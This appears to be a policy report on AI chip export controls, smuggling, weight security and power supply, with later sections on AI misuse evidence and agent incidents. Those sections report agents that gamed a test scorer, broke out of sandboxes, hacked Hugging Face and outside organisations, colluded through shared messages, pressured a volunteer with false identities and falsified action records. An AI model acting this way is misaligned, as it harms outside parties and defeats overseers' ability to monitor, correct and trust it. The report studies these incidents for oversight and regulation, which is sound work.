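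## Chips, electricity and model security as national resources

Treasury Secretary Bessent has claimed that China is years behind in chips. This is easier to check than most claims about superintelligence, because there are records of factories, power stations and export licences. Those records show that the United States has a very large lead in computing and a much smaller one in models. The difference matters for any strategy of denying chips to a rival, because such a strategy assumes that a rival without chips will also lack good AI.

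### Following a chip to the data centre

Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects made in a few factories. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare AI chips to uranium, which governments could ration because bombs needed it. The comparison is imperfect because chips, unlike uranium, can be used remotely. A company in Shanghai can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia.

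Nvidia designs its chips in California. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the designs onto silicon wafers with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. TSMC then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which come from South Korea. Other manufacturers build the chips into servers, which they ship to data centres.

| Stage | Who does it | How a government can intervene |
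|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD in the United States, Huawei in China | Set performance limits for exports, or deny a rival the design software |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Forbid factories to serve certain designers, or block sales of ASML's machines |
| Memory and packaging | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory, mostly TSMC for packaging | License memory exports, and make packagers check who designed a chip |
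| Servers and shipping | Assemblers such as Super Micro, then distributors | Record serial numbers, inspect warehouses and prosecute smugglers |
| Data centre | Cloud companies in dozens of countries | Check chips' locations and operators' customers, or refuse a power connection |

Control is easiest in the first three stages, where a handful of companies do all the work. Memory is currently the tightest constraint on China. Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to expanding Huawei's output, according to the Russian site ServerNews.

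### The rules in December 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department used to presume it would refuse applications to sell China second-tier chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Since January 2026, it has considered them case by case. The government planned to take a 25% fee on the H200 sales, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

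A rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of 10^27 operations would take more than a century with that much computing power, so the limit allows ordinary business but no frontier training. Linked data centres count as one. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Chips that run recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

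Exporters must also keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the operator won't supply the information, the exporter must resolve any doubt about ownership before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is a qualifying US-headquartered company. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for AI model weights. Nobody had enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it leaves the protection of weights mostly to the companies that own them.

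The legal basis for the November rule is shaky. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations. It had also backed a bill to authorize it to regulate the practice, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules banned the practice all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company challenging the rule could cite the agency's earlier advice. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

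### Chips that China licensed, rented and smuggled

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the first detailed licensing figures. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added nearly a fifth to China's compute, which the Institute for Progress puts at 4.6 million H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one H100). But *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the disclosures list the big approved orders as "not shipped". A Commerce official told the committee in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

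Renting and smuggling have mattered much more. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power this year and smuggled chips 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal.

All estimates of chip smuggling involve extrapolation. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, built a model from known cases (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, then allowed for undetected smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use trade statistics, in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because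 China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where they were first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers. The analysts, who also sell the underlying data, infer the presence of AI chips from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is suggestive evidence.

| Source | Period | Estimated smuggling to China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
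| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 22% of China's compute, or about 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips, as much power as about 1.1 million H100s draw |

The estimates cover different periods and count slightly different things, but the three newest are compatible, and in all of them smuggling is far larger than the licensed trade.

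*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the routes by which AI chips reach China through Chinese universities and South-East Asian middlemen. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in March US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. In another case, an indictment alleges that a company showed a visiting US officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Only eight such officers worked worldwide last year. Their number should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

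### How much of the lead comes from chip controls

China cannot yet replace American chips with its own. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) write that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that put Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of American production.

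The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief puts the gap between the models at only two to three months, but gives no source.

A rough calculation shows what a 16-fold advantage is worth in time. Training compute and software efficiency together grow about 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3). If one country has G times as much compute as another and both use equally good software, its lead in months is

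12 × ln(G) / ln(13.5)

For G = 16 this gives about 13 months. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that the Institute for Progress reached the same figure and found that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, cuts the lead by about half. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. China rejects the accusation.

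| American advantage in compute | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation wins back half |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 8-fold | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 16-fold (today) | 12.8 months | 6.4 months |
| 32-fold | 16 months | 8 months |
| 256-fold | 25.6 months | 12.8 months |

On these assumptions, the November rule would do little to lengthen the lead in models. Cutting off the 24% of its compute that China rents would raise the compute advantage from 16-fold to 21-fold and extend the lead by about three weeks. Ending all smuggling as well would bring the total gain to about six weeks. Stopping distillation would double the lead, which would require a 256-fold compute advantage to achieve with chips alone.

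The same method gives a rough estimate of how much controls have added to the lead so far. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's. If computing power were proportional to that spending, the American companies would have 7.5 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, and the lead would be about four and a half months. Controls would then account for roughly two months of today's lead. The true figure is probably higher, since Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips.

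So export controls preserve a lead in computing but help only modestly to preserve one in models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap in models to as much as nine months. In the calculation, the gap would reach nine months if distillation recovered 30% of the lead instead of half.

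Chips also matter after training. A country with a sixteenth as many chips as a rival can run only about a sixteenth as many copies of an equally good model, which is a serious handicap if AI systems do the research or much of the economy's work.

Nobody has said how long a lead would be enough. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and some officials and analysts want tighter controls for that reason. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer. Without an answer, a government that tries to gain time so it can slow down can keep doing so indefinitely without ever slowing down.

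### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

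A server in Singapore can prove that a chip isn't in China if the chip replies within 13 milliseconds, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, too far for light to make the round trip in that time. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would need at least 3 milliseconds to reply through glass fibre, where light travels at about two thirds of its full speed, which leaves plenty of room for detours in the network. The method is much weaker near a border. A server in Hanoi, about 150 kilometres from China, would need a reply within one millisecond, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long.

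A late reply is inconclusive because a slow network may have caused it. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another device answer in its place. Smugglers can also disconnect a chip, though its failure to reply would be a reason to inspect. The test also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so it would have passed every chip in Malaysia that Chinese companies rented.

Reuters reports that Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country a chip is in, and offers it to customers as an option. Nvidia opposes the Chip Security Act, a proposed law that would make location checks compulsory. Congress may attach the act to the annual defence bill in December. Smugglers won't choose to be tracked, so optional software catches few of them, though it helps honest customers show that they haven't diverted their chips.

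### Protecting model weights

A rival that stole a leading model's weights would catch up in a day. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into a data centre, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
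|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Days of work and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, months and $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states | 1,000 people, years and $1 billion |

A superintelligence project would be a top-priority target, so it needs security level 5, the highest in RAND's 2024 framework for protecting model weights. RAND judged that companies couldn't yet reach that level and would probably need help from national security agencies. It recommended that they start by reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them.

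In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard, roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model (a trillion parameters at one byte each) would take about four months. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends higher levels on RAND's scale for more capable models. These are the companies' own accounts of their security. A developer may not know that its defences have failed, because stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place.

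Stronger security slows researchers down because they can't handle the model weights freely, which is a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors. It also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage.

### Open-weight releases and denial

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so open-weight models trail American ones by at most about as long as Chinese models do. An ability that exists only inside an American company today will probably be available for download in six or seven months. Some dangerous abilities may take longer. Heffernan reports that a joint US-UK assessment found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

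Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Denying chips won't stop people from running it, because eight H100s have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Chip controls and weight security therefore mostly delay terrorists and small states, and defenders have to use that time to patch software and prepare for new pathogens. Chip controls can still limit how many copies China runs.

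Washington can't solve this by stopping American developers from releasing open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese ones because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. The committee wants the United States to build a competitive alternative. That would reduce dependence on China, but if the American open-weight models were better than the Chinese ones, they would also shorten the lag between frontier models and openly available ones, and a strategy of denial depends on that lag. A government could reasonably support releases well behind the frontier and oppose those that add a dangerous new ability.

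### Factories outside Taiwan

Taiwan makes roughly nine tenths of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island. A blockade would also cut off the supply to the United States, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want chip factories built in the United States.

TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. The first factory began mass production in late 2024 and was making Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year later, though the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC expects the finished site to hold about 30% of its most advanced capacity, so losing Taiwan would still remove most of the supply.

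AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5–20% more than those from Taiwan. This hardly matters for AI, because the silicon in an H100 costs a few hundred dollars to make and the chip sells for around $30,000, so the premium would be less than 1% of the price. The bigger obstacles to making chips in the US are the capital required, the years of construction and the shortage of experienced engineers. The US government has covered part of the capital with $39 billion in manufacturing grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

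Taiwanese people have mixed feelings about moving chip production to the United States. Many think the world's need for their factories gives allies a reason to defend Taiwan, and every plant in Arizona weakens that reason a little. Export controls also reduce what China would lose by stopping chip production in Taiwan, because they limit how many Taiwanese chips it can buy.

### Electricity and money

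American data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 6.7–12% by 2028. Delay is a bigger obstacle than price. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs around $50 billion to build and equip, while its electricity costs roughly half a billion dollars a year at $60 a megawatt-hour, so its owner would pay double for power that came a year sooner. But power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier, and manufacturers of gas turbines have long backlogs. A government can therefore help more by speeding up permits and transmission lines than by subsidising power. It also has to decide whether AI companies or households pay for the new lines.

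China, by contrast, adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to The Cipher Brief, but its chips do less computing per megawatt. Huawei's flagship site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI servers, yet it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre (Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Epoch put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September, so Horinger has 30% of the power and does roughly a quarter as much computing per megawatt. Cheap electricity makes up for some of this, but China is still short of money and chips.

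The $764 billion in American spending equals about 2.4% of US GDP, six times the 0.4% that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project. Private investors provide nearly all of it. If they lost confidence, the government would have to accept a slower build-up or pay for it itself.

### AI scientists

According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number of them stay there to work. American laboratories have long relied on those who leave. Recruiting a scientist from China strengthens the United States and weakens China, and few other measures do both so cheaply.

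In September 2025 President Trump made it more expensive to recruit AI researchers from abroad by imposing a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. A leading AI company can easily afford that for a star researcher, but a university or a start-up often can't.

Recruitment also conflicts with weight security. Protection at level 4 or 5 requires careful vetting of anyone near the weights, and China's government can put pressure on Chinese researchers through their relatives at home. Excluding all Chinese researchers would be a serious loss of talent, but restricting access to the weights would let most of them keep working.

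### Denying chips, selling them and keeping allies

The chips BIS approved would have brought in about $26 billion at $30,000 each, including $6.6 billion for the Treasury. Supporters of the sales also argue that they pay for Nvidia's research, keep Chinese programmers on its software and deprive Huawei of customers. The argument about Huawei's customers is the weakest for now, because production limits Huawei's sales and more customers would not get it more memory chips. It will become stronger if Huawei can produce more.

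Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between trading controls for Chinese concessions and enforcing them firmly, and considers a middle path more likely. But a middle path could lead Beijing and companies to believe that every control is negotiable. Beijing would then keep bargaining for exceptions, and companies would delay costly compliance.

American chip policy is aimed at China, but much of the burden falls on South-East Asian governments. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, much of it to serve Chinese customers. The November rule favours American companies as buyers of chips, so those governments may see it as protection for Amazon and Microsoft as much as a security measure. But Washington needs their police and customs officers to catch smugglers.

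The rule could also make smuggling worse. Mint reports that people in the industry expect some small operators with only Chinese customers to send their chips to China instead of giving up the business. Operators who rent out chips can cut off a customer when the rules change, and several have contracts that allow this, but Washington can do almost nothing about a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre.

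## Evidence on misuse and loss of control

Chip controls and weight security mostly give a state more time to prepare. How badly it needs that time depends on how much today's models already help attackers and how often AI agents do things their operators never intended. Controlled trials can measure such effects, but only for the models and conditions they cover. Incident reports show what can happen to real people and companies, but seldom how often, and most come from the organisation whose agents misbehaved.

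### A trial with novices in biology

The most careful evidence on biological misuse comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models without safety filters from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants technique or gave them a protocol. Their main goal was to complete three tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

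Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

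The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

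The trial's result also may not hold for newer models. Participants worked mostly with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, an error that later models may make less often. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so governments are setting policy for current models using data on 2025 models.

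### Attacks on simulated networks

The evidence on hacking is more recent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and instructs AI agents to break into them. The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the May results from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and the December results from its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

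| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower: industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
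| December | Zero Energy: strong defences and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with any true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six between versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only one time in twenty.

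AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours on its fastest run, and the median was about 15 hours and $168.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target in some ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also ran without the safeguards in the public versions, so the results best describe what someone could do with stolen weights. Irregular, a security company, evaluated the same model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and none of the model's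 successful attacks was against a fully hardened target. The two findings may differ only because the testers defined "hardened" differently.

Attackers already use AI against governments. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. The article doesn't explain how much AI contributed to these attacks, and skilled hackers broke into ministries long before they had AI.

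### Attackers, defenders and slow patching

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because operators leave software unpatched for years. AI makes flaws easier for both sides to find, but an attacker can exploit a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a fix, release it and get every user to install it.

If attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, a hospital that installs fixes after 40 days is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 39 days. A company that installs fixes on the first day is not exposed in either case. AI therefore harms organisations that patch slowly much more than those that patch quickly. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if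 they can't patch or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

A flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much web software, gives some support to both sides of the argument. Brotli's developers fixed the error in February 2026, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but didn't release a new version. OpenAI's agents discovered the danger months later while testing the company's defences, and updated versions followed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. An attacker's AI could have found it first. But defenders often get new models earlier than attackers do, and they can test their own networks for the same $168 that an attack can cost.

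The attackers' advantage in hacking thus comes partly from how organisations behave, and a government can change that behaviour by paying for repairs and giving defenders early access to new models. It has little time to do so, because open-weight models are not far behind the best ones in hacking ability. In 2025 AISI found that they trailed by six to ten months, and it found a smaller gap in later tests, although those covered progress only up to February 2026.

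The argument that attackers have the advantage is stronger for biology than for hacking, because no quick update can protect a whole population. There is stronger evidence, however, that AI has made novices dangerous as hackers.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents can also attack without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the internet or to other agents.

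Some tasks were impossible because the test's designers had included flaws that agents could not use to break in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the non-profit Redwood Research, reports that agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them began leaving messages for others in a shared software store, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They made up at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its production systems between 11 and 13 July and copied private code.

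Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get around.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and concerned activity inside its network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and realised that both companies were investigating the same agents. OpenAI stopped the test and, by 25 July, had stopped all training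 and use of the research model.

It had missed several earlier chances. In May, agents in training had left each other messages and reached the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June, an alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were misusing the software store, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff closed the routes they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another route the next day.

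METR's investigators found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though only in small trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, falsified records are a serious problem for anyone who supervises agents by reading their transcripts.

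### Anthropic's breaches and AISI's live-internet runs

Other organisations soon found similar behaviour. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

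AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of an alert about unusual data leaving its research systems. It found no resulting harm, but the agents had been active since 25 July.

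AISI counted such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures aren't reliable rates, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and some agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left online. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and, in some runs, had mistakenly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake doesn't fully explain the actions, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they could have solved the task by permitted means. According to OpenAI, the task instructions had named several systems as out of scope.

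In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

### Containment now and with superintelligence

The incidents are good evidence that containment is unreliable even at organisations with expert security staff. The failures were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging alerts, configuring tests wrongly and giving agents more access than the task required. Agents do not need to be superintelligent to exploit such mistakes. None of these agents was, and they still made substantial progress by persisting, working in large numbers and using passwords that people had left exposed online.

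For the same reason, the incidents are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. The agents pursued the narrow goal of passing a test, and people could still stop them, which nobody could do in a full loss of control. OpenAI's staff lost track of what their agents were doing for about twelve days, but they shut down the test soon after they understood.

The main disagreement is over whether the behaviour would become more dangerous as agents become more capable. Finding allies, gaining access and altering records all helped the agents pursue a test score. These actions would help with almost any other goal, so a more capable agent might do the same things better. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. A more hopeful view is that the agents ran without normal safeguards,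 and OpenAI maintains that the monitoring it uses for its products would have flagged the attack. This is less reassuring about research than about products, because companies will use the most capable models internally first, and the internal monitoring failed.

### What a state would need

A government can't rely on companies to test for every danger, because some of the necessary knowledge is secret. Officials with security clearances know which steps in making a weapon terrorists have failed at and how government networks are defended. They can use that knowledge to test a model without revealing it to the company. A government could also repeat the biology trial with each new generation of models. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, when better models were already on sale, so a government would need to run trials continuously and report results early.

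Testing before release would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Tests need to take place before a company uses a model widely internally, and they need safe facilities. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident and resumed most testing only around 1 October, once it had added tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

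Incident reporting would have helped most in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. An agency that knew what OpenAI's staff had found on 5 July might have made the link sooner, or questioned the decision to resume testing. The duty to report should therefore also cover near misses. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions tied to its agents, so incidents that nobody outside the company knew about were common.

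Outside evaluators need more independence than METR and Redwood had. To its credit, OpenAI invited them, gave them over a thousand transcripts and paid them nothing. But it also chose the scope, which excluded the quality of its safeguards, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The three investigators spent six days on its premises and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to examine root causes, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, which could take weeks or months. In aviation, the US government gives that job to the National Transportation Safety Board, and airlines cannot decide whether it investigates or when it leaves.

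A developer could also be required to submit a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. British regulators have required them for offshore oil platforms since the aftermath of the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988. For the July test, OpenAI would have had to argue that its agents couldn't reach the internet or contact one another, and that staff would stop them if they did. Its own records from May to early July contradicted every part of that argument. Submitting the case before training matters because some of the agents first misbehaved during training.

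If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so a developer whose safety case relies on testing would need 30,000 clean runs to show that fewer than one in 10,000 goes wrong. This assumes that agents behave the same way when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Tests on weaker systems would prove little about a superintelligence, and the safety case would rest on containing a system better than its builders at finding flaws. A regulator might have to conclude that no convincing safety case exists yet.

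That conclusion would be useless without the power to halt a run. On 27 June, on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the run. They had little reason to expect what followed, and their company would bear the cost of stopping. A regulator could order a halt when, for example, an agent reaches the internet without permission. To limit the disruption from false alarms, the order could lapse after a few days unless the regulator justified an extension.

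### Whether voluntary restraint is enough

Companies stopped work several times in 2026 without any such order.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack | Indefinitely, with the weights in restricted storage |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
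| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October, at most 11 days after the incident |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The last entry comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

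It can reasonably be argued that voluntary action by the companies is enough. They understand their systems better than any regulator does and can stop a run within hours. They also have commercial reasons to do so, since few customers would buy an agent that might attack outsiders. OpenAI gave up a release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, it also announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. Compulsory rules might make companies less open. METR acknowledges that when it edited its report, it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

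The record supports this argument for short pauses after a visible failure. But most of the pauses came after agents had exceeded their permitted limits, and each company decided when to resume. OpenAI's August pause did not prevent another research model from gaining limited internet access in September. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

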